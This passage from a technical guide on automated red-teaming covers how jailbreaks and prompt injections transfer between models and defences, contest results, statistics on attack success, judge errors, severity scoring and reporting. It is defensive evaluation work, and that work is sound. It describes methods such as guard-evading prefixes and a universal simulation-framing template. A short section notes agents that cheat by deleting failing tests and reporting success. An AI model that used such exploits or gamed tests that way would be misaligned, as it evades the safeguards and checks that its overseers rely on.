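9. **Send honest requests to both versions.** Include borderline ones, and include legitimate tasks whose data contains an attack.
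10. **Compare the versions in live use.** Where the possible harm is small, give a random half of users the new version for a few weeks, so that other changes affect both halves equally. Where it is serious, protect everyone, and run the old version silently on the same requests to see which attacks it would have missed. Publish the number of attempts with the success rate.

The pattern of results helps locate a fault. If replayed attacks fail but the original attacker soon succeeds again, the patch has probably fitted the wording of the old exploits, and the defender should re-examine what made them work. If the original attacker fails and the unfamiliar one succeeds, the search that produced the patch was too narrow. If results improve on every test while live misuse stays the same, either the patch isn't running everywhere or attackers are using a method that nobody tested.

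The defender can use the attacks from steps 4 to 6 to write the next patch. Those attacks then go into the replay collection, and the next round needs another unfamiliar attacker. Test questions also need replacing after use, so Skye and Eam kept half of theirs for one final measurement.

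## Checking whether exploits transfer to other models and defences

An exploit transfers if it also works on a system other than the one where the attacker found it, or for a different purpose. This matters to defenders because an attacker can develop an exploit unobserved on a free model and then use it against a commercial one. Transfer also helps in judging a patch, because if one exploit works on many systems, they probably share a weakness, and a patch that only blocks the exploit's wording is unlikely to hold.

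### What can carry over

An attacker may reuse an exploit on another model, or on the same model behind a stronger defence. For example, a prompt that beats level 3 of Gandalf may fail at level 4, where a second model reads the reply.

An exploit developed for one harmful request can also work on others. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, attached GCG suffixes to requests they had not been optimised for. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes a search for a random-looking prefix that stops a guard from flagging a harmful question. A prefix optimised on a single question also worked for many unseen ones. Developing the attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers took 660,000 queries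 and cost $330, but an attacker only has to do this once to ask many different questions.

A search method may transfer to other models even when the exploits it finds don't. In *Claudini*, coding agents developed attack programs on models unrelated to Meta-SecAlign, and the best program then found new suffixes for Meta-SecAlign.

### Building a transfer table

A transfer table records how often the exploits found against each defence work on all the others. A builder can make one as follows:

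1. Take the same number of confirmed exploits from each defence, after removing near-copies.
2. Send every exploit, unchanged, to every defence, including the one it came from.
3. Repeat each one about ten times in new sessions, with new passwords if the game uses them.
4. Send the plain request too, without any exploit, to get a baseline.
5. Use the same judge throughout, and report the number of attempts with each rate.

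In an invented example, a password game has three levels. At the first level, the target's system prompt includes an instruction to keep the password secret. The second level has no such instruction, but a separate model checks each reply. The third level has both defences. The builder takes 20 exploits from each level and sends each one ten times to every level, so each figure in the table comes from 200 attempts.

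| Exploits found against | Success on instruction only | Success on checker only | Success on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Checker only | 15% | 70% | 5% |
| Both together | 85% | 75% | 60% |

Each figure on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how often exploits work against the target they were found on. It is the baseline for the other figures in its row. If exploits work only 60% of the time on their original target, a 55% success rate on another target means they have transferred almost completely.

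The exploits in the bottom row work at every level, so some of them may be universal. Those in the middle row fool only the checker. They ask for the password openly, so a simple instruction stops most of them. Between the first and third levels, exploits from the harder level beat the easier one 85% of the time, but only 2% work in the other direction. This makes sense because anyone who beats the combined level has already found a way past the instruction.

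You can't identify a universal exploit from an average. The 75% in the bottom row could come from 15 exploits that always work and five that never do, so the builder also needs the results for each exploit. Ten attempts is a small sample for this, because an exploit that works 20% of the time will fail all ten in about 11% of cases.

Comparing an attack's success rate with a no-attack baseline can change the conclusion about whether it transfers. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test of attack images made on a model with 7 billion parameters. The images succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-5 and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the same requests without any attack succeeded 24% and 30% of the time, respectively. The images therefore had hardly any effect on GPT-5 and may even have made Claude less likely to comply.

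### Transfer between Gandalf levels

In the layering test on the Gandalf data, Pfister and colleagues sent the same prompts to all three C levels (the word check, the model checker and the long instruction), so the results are close to a transfer table. About 72% of the prompts got past one or two of these defences but not all three, so the success of most prompts depended on the defence.

This falls short of a transfer table in two ways. The prompts include the last attempts of players who gave up, so many were never confirmed exploits. The published results also pool prompts from all three levels, which hides any one-way relation between the levels. The dataset is public, so someone could repeat the test using only successful prompts and keeping the levels separate.

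Pfister and colleagues also sent old prompts to GPT-4o, a model that hadn't been part of the game. More of these prompts went unblocked than on the earlier models, but this doesn't show that more attacks transferred, because many of GPT-4o's replies withheld the password without using any of the standard refusal phrases.

### A contest across 13 models

The best evidence on transfer between models comes from the late-2025 contest whose scenarios OpenAI later gave to GPT-Red. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each contestant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios they had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. The models ran without guards.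 Contestants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant.

For the transfer test, Dziemian and colleagues chose up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on every model that could handle the scenario, and added two models that hadn't been in the contest.

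| Attacks found against | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat Opus, the most resistant model, usually worked on the others too, but hardly any attacks that beat the others worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on resistant models exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. A simpler possibility is that attacks differ in overall strength and models in overall resistance, so only the strongest attacks beat Opus, and those should beat the less resistant models as well. Contestants could also develop an attack on one model and adapt it for another,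 which may have inflated the transfer rates.

Other studies report the same one-way pattern. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from a small Llama model worked better on a less resistant Qwen model than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, also reports that attacks transfer more easily from advanced models to weaker ones. A builder with a limited budget should therefore search against the hardest defence first, provided the attacker can beat it, because otherwise there will be no exploits to transfer.

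When Dziemian and colleagues calculated each model's overall rate, they included the attacks originally found on that model. Opus fell to 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks, or about 67. At least half of the 44 attacks found on Opus worked again, accounting for 22 or more of these successes, so attacks found on other models succeeded at most about 1.7% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, fell to 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody had searched for attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, so this difference may overstate the improvement.

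The contest also produced something close to a universal attack. One contestant submitted 63 nearly identical texts that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel. With small changes of wording, they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, though not every copy worked on all nine. The template therefore transferred to new goals as well as new models.

A transfer table can also help researchers decide what to publish. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model, and shared more dangerous attacks only with AI companies and government institutes.

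### From small open models to frontier systems

The contestants attacked commercial models directly, but an attacker who wants to avoid detection would prefer to develop jailbreaks on an open model run on their own computer. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 interview with Matt Fredrikson of Gray Swan AI, the company that ran the contest, covers jailbreaks that transferred directly from small open models to frontier systems. The published results on transfer are more mixed.

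Transfer between models became widely known in 2023, when the paper that introduced GCG reported that suffixes optimised on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots. Later tests found this unreliable. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimised an improved kind of suffix on Vicuna-7B. It succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low, and those of ordinary GCG were lower still. Optimising on several source models helps somewhat. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), adding source models that split text into tokens differently raised success on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%. All these targets are now very old. Wallace and colleagues list difficulty transferring to new models as one weakness of such suffixes.

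Attacks written in ordinary language seem to transfer better. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested prompts found on Vicuna, and PAIR's prompts transferred more often than GCG's to every model except GPT-3.5.

*JailBound* (2026) developed jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. On average they succeeded 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. Some prompts came from the points where the search had pushed hardest against Qwen, and others from points where Qwen's safety behaviour was most sensitive. The second kind transferred better to all three models. On Opus, it succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 13.7% for the first kind. The likely reason is overfitting, since pushing an attack further against one model also fits it to that model's quirks. A builder who wants exploits that transfer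 therefore shouldn't select them only by their score on the model used to develop them.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took the 40 most harmful conversations its search had found on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and replayed them word for word on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It reports high transfer rates, but two of the three targets also come from OpenAI, so they may have more in common with gpt-oss-120B than an unrelated model would. The judge was also gpt-oss-120B, and a judge from another company would have made the result more convincing.

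Together, these studies show that home-made attacks sometimes work on commercial models, though success varies widely with the target and the type of attack. None of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Why the same attack works on different models

Researchers have offered three main, overlapping explanations for why exploits transfer between models. Models learn from similar text, some learn from each other's answers, and developers train them to refuse in similar ways.

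*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* suggests that PAIR's readable prompts transfer because they target weaknesses that models share from learning on similar data. This is plausible, but the comparison didn't vary the training data. The prompts could equally transfer because any model can follow a readable request more easily than a string of odd characters.

Distillation, in which one model trains on another's answers, could explain why GPT-3.5 was the exception. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so a suffix optimized against Vicuna might also work on GPT-3.5. The original GCG paper suggested this as a reason for its better results on OpenAI's models. Alternatively, GPT-3.5 may have been easy to break.

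Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea more directly. They gave 20 open models the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts and collected ten answers to each. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 prompts whose internal representations were closest to it, and then calculated

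similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

where G and G′ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models. The score is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none. Among very similar models, an attack's strength on one was always a good guide to its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so similarity isn't the only cause.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar. They trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful ones, so the student never saw how the teacher answered a harmful request. In one student-teacher pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, strong attacks on the student became more successful on the teacher, including new attacks optimised on the student after training.

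This is the best evidence for any of the explanations because it comes from an experiment. However, the added refusals may have made the student harder to break, and attacks on such models tend to transfer better anyway. Training a student only on its own refusals would show how much of the effect comes from the teacher.

The third explanation, common safety training, has some support from inside the models. Ball and colleagues used what researchers call the refusal direction, v, which is the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. They measured how far a suffix moves the model away from refusal:

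push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩

Here a is the model's internal state for the plain request, a′ is its state with the suffix added, and the brackets measure how far each state points along v. Across 10,000 suffixes for each of four small models, suffixes with a stronger push worked on more requests. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other. This helps explain why suffixes transfer to other goals, because they weaken refusal in general and depend little on the topic.

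It is weaker evidence about transfer between companies' models. Two models may have similar refusal mechanisms because of their safety training, or because they learned similar concepts from similar text. To tell these causes apart, an experiment would have to start from one base model and vary only the safety training, and none of these studies did that.

### When an exploit fails to transfer

A low transfer rate does not show that a model is hard to attack. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 queries to break one model, and none of its exploits works on a second. Starting again on the second model, it finds a new exploit after 1,200 queries. The transfer rate is 0%, but the second model took only 20% more queries to break. Similarly, in GPT-Red's early test, the same attacker beat all nine defenders, although many of the attacks that worked on one defender failed on others.

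Public rankings can also omit attackers that adapt. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four frontier models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. It found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at under $300 each. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the team combined known jailbreaks and a few of its own into about 1,500 attacks, and deliberately left out attackers that learn from refusals. The large gap between the two pairs of models matters because most people will try cheap copied attacks, but the test doesn't show how the better pair would do against an attacker that revises its attempts.

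Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that every frontier model tested was still vulnerable to jailbreaks, although the time needed to jailbreak some of them had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

For each defence, a transfer table should also include the number of queries a search needs from scratch and the number it needs when it starts from an exploit found against another model or defence. If the second number is much lower, the old exploit helped the search even though its exact text failed.

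### Moving a patch to another model

Patches can also transfer. A developer may want to reuse a system prompt with next year's model or put one guard in front of several targets. The randomised Gandalf experiment is a useful test because Pfister and colleagues used the same kinds of defence with three models. These are the results for the general assistant.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
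|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who failed against the one-sentence instruction | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| Attackers who failed against the word check | 52% | 66% | 43% |
| Attackers who failed against the model checker | 15% | 56% | 39% |
| Attackers who failed against the long instruction | 82% | 88% | 93% |
| Ordinary prompts refused under the long instruction | 5.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The long instruction was the strongest of these defences on all three models, so its protection transferred fairly well, but its side effects differed between models. With this instruction, GPT-3.5 wrongly refused 5.6% of ordinary prompts, many times the rate for the other two. A developer who moves a prompt patch to a new model therefore has to retest it on ordinary prompts, even if it performs well against attacks.

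The model checker's results varied most, but this isn't a fair test of moving a guard to a new target, because changing the target also changed the model behind the checker.

A fixed guard that reads only the user's message makes the same decisions whichever model it protects, but the protection it gives can still differ between models. Suppose it blocks 90 of 100 attacks. If two of the remaining ten work on one model and nine work on another, the attack success rate is 2% for the first and 9% for the second. A guard that reads replies is even less predictable, because each model writes different replies. EvoSafety's memory of attacks also helped a small target much more than a large one.

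*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) tries to use transfer for defence. If a jailbreak aimed at a large model also works on a small one, the small model can be used to flag the prompt before it reaches the large one. In one example, a prompt developed against a Llama model with 70 billion parameters also drew an unsafe answer from OPT-125m, a model hundreds of times smaller. But OPT-125m had no safety training to overcome, so its answer is weak evidence that the jailbreak transferred. The one-way pattern in the contest suggests that this approach could catch many attacks, but a small model may miss one that uses a cipher only the large model can read.

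Another reason Angell and colleagues prefer guards outside the model is that attackers can imitate a model by training another on its harmless answers, which stronger refusals won't prevent. A separate guard is also easier to update. But if many products share one guard, an exploit that gets past it, such as the prefixes in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, removes that layer of protection from all of them. Each product then relies on its own target model to refuse, so a developer should also test every target with the guard switched off.

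## What automated red-teaming can and cannot show about safety

A confirmed exploit proves that a defence can fail. It doesn't show how many other exploits exist or how much harm this one could do. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The target may be secure, but it's also possible that the attacker was weak, the budget was too small, or the judge missed a successful attack.

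### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose an attacker makes 300 independent attempts and they all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen only 0.99^300 ≈ 4.9% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After n failures, the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n.

The bound holds only for attacks drawn the same way as those 300. Suppose the attacker uses ciphers in 1% of its attempts, half of all cipher attacks work on this target, and no other attacks do. The attacker's overall success rate is 0.5%, so there is a 22% chance that all 300 attempts fail. The 1% bound is correct for this attacker, but an outsider who sends only cipher attacks would succeed half the time.

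The attempts also have to be independent. If the tester sent 30 requests ten times each, and each request either always works or never does, there are only 30 independent results and the bound rises to about 10%. When an attacker learns from each reply, the messages in a search depend on each other, so the whole search counts as one trial. After five complete searches without a success, the chance that a sixth would succeed could still be as high as 45%.

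Even a valid 1% bound is weak protection against someone who keeps trying, since 100 attempts with a 1% chance each have a 63% chance of at least one success. To show that this chance is below 5% for 100 attempts, the tester needs about 5,800 independent failed attacks.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain FAR.AI's ranking of frontier models in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They split known jailbreaks into 67 components, which form more than 100 million valid combinations, and tested 1,000 random combinations on each model. They call a combination universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. None was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the formula at most 0.3% of all combinations are, which could still be about 300,000. Another 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer also failed. This is further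 evidence of robustness, but the formula can't include them because they weren't chosen at random.

### The attacker's ability

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how attack success depends on the gap in ability between attacker and target. They tested more than 600 pairs of models with four attack methods, including PAIR and TAP. They first fine-tuned 22 open models to stop refusing, so that reluctance to attack wouldn't distort the results. They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

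Averaged over all targets, an attacker's success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Against any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve. With logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the typical curve is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

By this formula, an attacker that matches its target in ability succeeds on about 31% of requests. The best attacker in the study scored about 62%. It would succeed on about 20% of requests against a target that scores 70%, and about 9% against one that scores 80%. A developer who upgrades the target but keeps the old attacker would therefore see fewer successful attacks even without improving the safeguards.

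Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. However, four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than expected from their scores, probably because of their safety training. Davies, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, attributes recent gains in robustness mainly to investment in safeguards. In a contest with human attackers, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests, a difference that general ability can't explain because the model was the same.

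These findings are compatible. The models that Panfilov and colleagues tested ranged from a Llama with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, and the contest models probably differed much less in ability. Among models of similar ability, the work put into safeguards is likely to matter more.

Exam scores can also be a poor guide to how well a model attacks. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four reasoning models try to get nine target models to answer 70 harmful requests. For 90% of the requests, DeepSeek-R1 got a fully harmful answer from at least one target. Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%, largely because it kept revealing its plans to the target, and sometimes tried to prevent the jailbreak instead of carrying it out.

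Training can make a small model a strong attacker. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with one billion parameters that learned to jailbreak much larger models through reinforcement learning. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker without tools to persuade a safety-trained agent to misuse the agent's tools. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may miss such cases, because this training improves the attacker without changing its exam score.

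Attack methods improve too. The agents in *Claudini* built search algorithms stronger than those people had published, so a search that found no attack last year is weak evidence that an attacker would fail today. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

### Errors by the judge

Nicola Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the study with 7,826 harmful requests, shows how much a result can depend on the judge. Its first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judge models and counted 1,620 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and 702 from Claude Fable 5. But one judge confirmed nearly every answer it was given as harmful, so an answer needed only one more vote to count. With the later panel, in which four of five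 judges had to agree, the counts fell to 1,315 and 620, drops of 19% and 12%.

The table covers the two attack families that Franco ran in full against all three models, with 15,652 attempts on each.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least three | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least four | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
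| All five | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule, but the order of the other two depends on how strict the panel is. Opus 4.8 looks worst if one vote is enough, and Fable 5.1 looks worst if three or more judges must agree. The bottom row mostly reflects one strict judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which confirmed 20% of the flagged answers, while the other four each confirmed between 58% and 67%.

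Franco also read a small sample of confirmed answers. About a fifth began with a refusal or a warning but then gave the harmful content, for example by listing manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". A judge that checks only the opening would misclassify these answers.

With known error rates, a tester can turn the earlier formula for judge error around to correct the measured rate. If a judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, a measured rate m corresponds to a true rate of about

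(m − f) / (t − f)

Timm and colleagues compared their automated judges with human labels on 600 answers. The judges missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At these rates, a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests would score about 58%, and it would have to work on about 98% to reach the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. Their counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably too low. Missed successes also raise the upper bound on the success rate after 300 recorded failures from 1% to about 1.3%.

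### Comparing success rates between studies

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each study measures it accurately. Comparing rates that estimate different quantities is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. The four studies in this table would not meet the first condition.

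| Study | One case | Chances to succeed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panfilov and colleagues | One request | Up to 25 answers, with the best of four attack methods | A judge marks any answer as harmful |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | One request | Ten turns in each of up to 36 pairings of attacker and target | The answer gets the top score on a six-point scale |
| Franco | One run of an attack on one request | Several revisions for some attacks, one try for others | Four of five judges agree |
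| Timm and colleagues | One jailbreak | One message per request, sometimes with a fixed follow-up | It works on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests |

One experiment can also produce very different success rates. Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall rate of 97%, because for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one pairing of attacker and target produced a fully harmful answer. In cybercrime, the category with the most successes, the rate was 7.9% of individual replies. Both figures are correct, but neither gives the chance that a typical attacker breaks a typical model. The researchers decline to compare their rate with those of other studies.

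The number of attempts per request can change how two settings compare, even when their average success rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 2 models at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the answers are. At all but the highest temperatures, about 20% of single attempts succeeded. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because the successes were spread over more requests.

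The test requests may not measure harm. One widely used set includes ten requests about political activities that were meant to violate OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of them would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

Franco's results also depend on whether unanswered attempts count. Tree search succeeded in 8.5% of all attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5, but among attempts that drew a reply, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%. Most of Fable 5's advantage under this attack therefore came from attempts that got no reply. Not replying still prevents harmful output, but the two models resist the attack about equally well when they do reply.

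Even a comparison within one study can test models under different conditions. Franco changed the attacker model before testing Fable 5.1, so part of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness may come from a stronger attacker.

### How serious a jailbreak is

A success rate gives equal weight to an insulting joke and a working cyberattack. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from level 0 (informational) to level 4 (critical). Reviewers score each jailbreak on four points:

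- capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- breadth: how many kinds of target or task it works on
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain it

The combined scores set a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Reviewers might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, or if no fix is likely soon. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is level 0, whatever its other scores.

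Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Other AI models are part of this baseline. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, sent 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to six models. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 44% of the prompts, while the two most resistant closed models did so for under 1%. A jailbreak that only gets a closed model to give the same help as the open one adds little to what an attacker can do.

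Scale AI grades individual conversations, while Anthropic grades the attack technique. Scale AI's graders first score the request without seeing the answer, then judge how much closer the answer brings the user to causing harm. They rate a working vulnerability scanner as a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user named a target. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

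Anthropic intends each severity level to be several times more serious than the one below, so a simple count of findings can mislead. If the factor is five, one critical jailbreak is as serious as 125 low-severity ones. A patch that stops 100 low-severity jailbreaks but misses the critical one would then remove less than half of the total severity.

The strongest jailbreaks can leave a model's performance nearly intact, although some testers have discounted jailbreaks because the tricks that get past safeguards can also make answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested boundary point jailbreaking, which searches for prefixes that stop a guard from detecting harmful requests. With Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, performance fell by only 2%, probably because the prefix leaves the question unchanged.

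Automated testing can measure a jailbreak's breadth fairly well by trying it on many tasks, but measuring capability gain usually takes experts who can judge whether an answer would help them. Timm and colleagues, for instance, checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. A common scale would still make such results easier to discuss. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed one modelled on CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws.

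### Behaviour without an attacker

Misuse tests measure how a model behaves when someone tries to make it break its rules. An agent can also cheat at a task when nobody is attacking it, and a test that counts only successful attacks won't record this. For example, a guard that screens for weapons instructions isn't designed to stop a coding agent that deletes a failing test and reports success.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures resistance to jailbreaks separately from behavior without an attacker. For Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance with biological weapons. On ordinary tasks, with no attacker, the model cheated in 8.0% of runs. A better guard could bring both jailbreak rates close to zero without changing how often the model cheats.

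Automated search could help with this problem too. The attacker would write realistic work tasks instead of jailbreaks, and the judge would look for cheating. But a search that favours tasks where the model cheats will overstate how often it cheats in normal use, and a failed search would have the same limits as before.

### Why use it anyway

Human testing also has most of these limits and is much harder to repeat, because people learn between sessions, get tired and move to other jobs. A program can send the same attacks to each new version of a model. Timm and colleagues ran the same tests on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. The number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks fell from ten to zero for biology but stayed about the same or rose in each of the other four domains, which a developer who tested only biology would have missed.

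Automated testing is also fast enough for a developer to test a patch, reject it and try another before release. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in one week, and Anvil can compare two versions of a classifier in about three hours.

Developers can train against a fixed test, so repeating it gradually turns it into a test of old attacks. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because companies patch the well-known wordings. They will also need to add new attacks as developers patch the current ones.

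### Whether cost is a better headline

A search can also measure how much an attack costs, which is useful when nearly every model fails eventually. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives each model a "price to break", which was $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,000 for the two models that withstood the attacks. A pass-or-fail result would rate Grok and Gemini the same, although Gemini cost almost five times as much to break.

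If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the first success costs c/p on average. After n failures, p could be as high as about 3/n, so the average cost is at least

c / (3/n) = cn/3

A failed search costing $3,000 supports a lower bound of only about $1,000, a third of the spending, on the cost of breaking a model. A tester can raise that bound just by spending more, if the search still fails. FAR.AI's $14,000 is a lower bound of this general kind, although its calculation also corrects for jailbreaks that overlap. It isn't an estimate of what the two models would cost to break.

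The figure also depends heavily on the attacker. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of the 500 chosen by the expert. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. If every test cost the same, an attacker with the expert's list would pay about $5 for Grok and $11 for Gemini, not counting the expert's time. FAR.AI also left out attacks that learn from the target's replies, such as boundary point jailbreaking, which beat an Anthropic guard for $330. That was a different test on a different system, so it doesn't contradict the $14,000 bound for Fable 5, but it shows how much the search method can change the price.

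Measuring an attack in dollars has its own problems. If the attacker pays for each query, a model with higher prices looks more secure, and the same attack gets cheaper when prices fall. Counting queries avoids this but leaves out the attacker's own computing. Davies uses the hours his team needs, which he calls a rough metric. Those hours will shrink as attackers automate more of the work.

The average cost of finding an exploit is also a more useful measure when each attacker has to find their own, because many will give up if the cost exceeds the reward. It is less useful if the first attacker posts a universal jailbreak online, since everyone else can then copy it. In that case, how discoverable the jailbreak is and how broadly it works matter more than the original cost of finding it.

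The cost of a successful attack is usually the better main measure for comparing two versions of a defence, provided that the attacker, judge and prices stay the same. It shows progress that a pass-or-fail result would hide, such as the threefold rise in the queries Anvil needed. To support a claim about safety, the developer should name the attacker and publish success rates at several budgets. The developer should also report the worst confirmed result, because a single success could be catastrophic even if the average cost is high.

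### A reporting checklist

The example column describes an invented test of a patched chatbot.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Model, version and date; search method; any training against this target | An open model with its refusals removed, using tree search, with no training on this target |
| Access | Whether the attacker saw replies, guard scores, weights or a description of the defence | Replies and refusal messages only |
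| Budget | Attempts per request, number of restarts, total cost, and success at several budgets | 300 requests, of which 2% broke within one attempt, 9% within ten and 21% within 100; five restarts; $4,000 in total |
| Judge and its error rate | The rule for success, and both error rates for each target | The judge missed 15% of real successes in 400 labelled answers, and people checked every answer it flagged |
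| Held-out tests | Requests, attacks and judges that played no part in making the patch | 150 new requests and an attacker built by another group |
| Over-refusal | Refusals of ordinary and borderline requests, before and after the patch | Ordinary: 0.2% before, 0.3% after. Borderline: 4% before, 7% after |
| Severity | Findings at each level, the worst one, and the tools used as a baseline | One high and 12 low, compared with public scanners and the best open-weight model |
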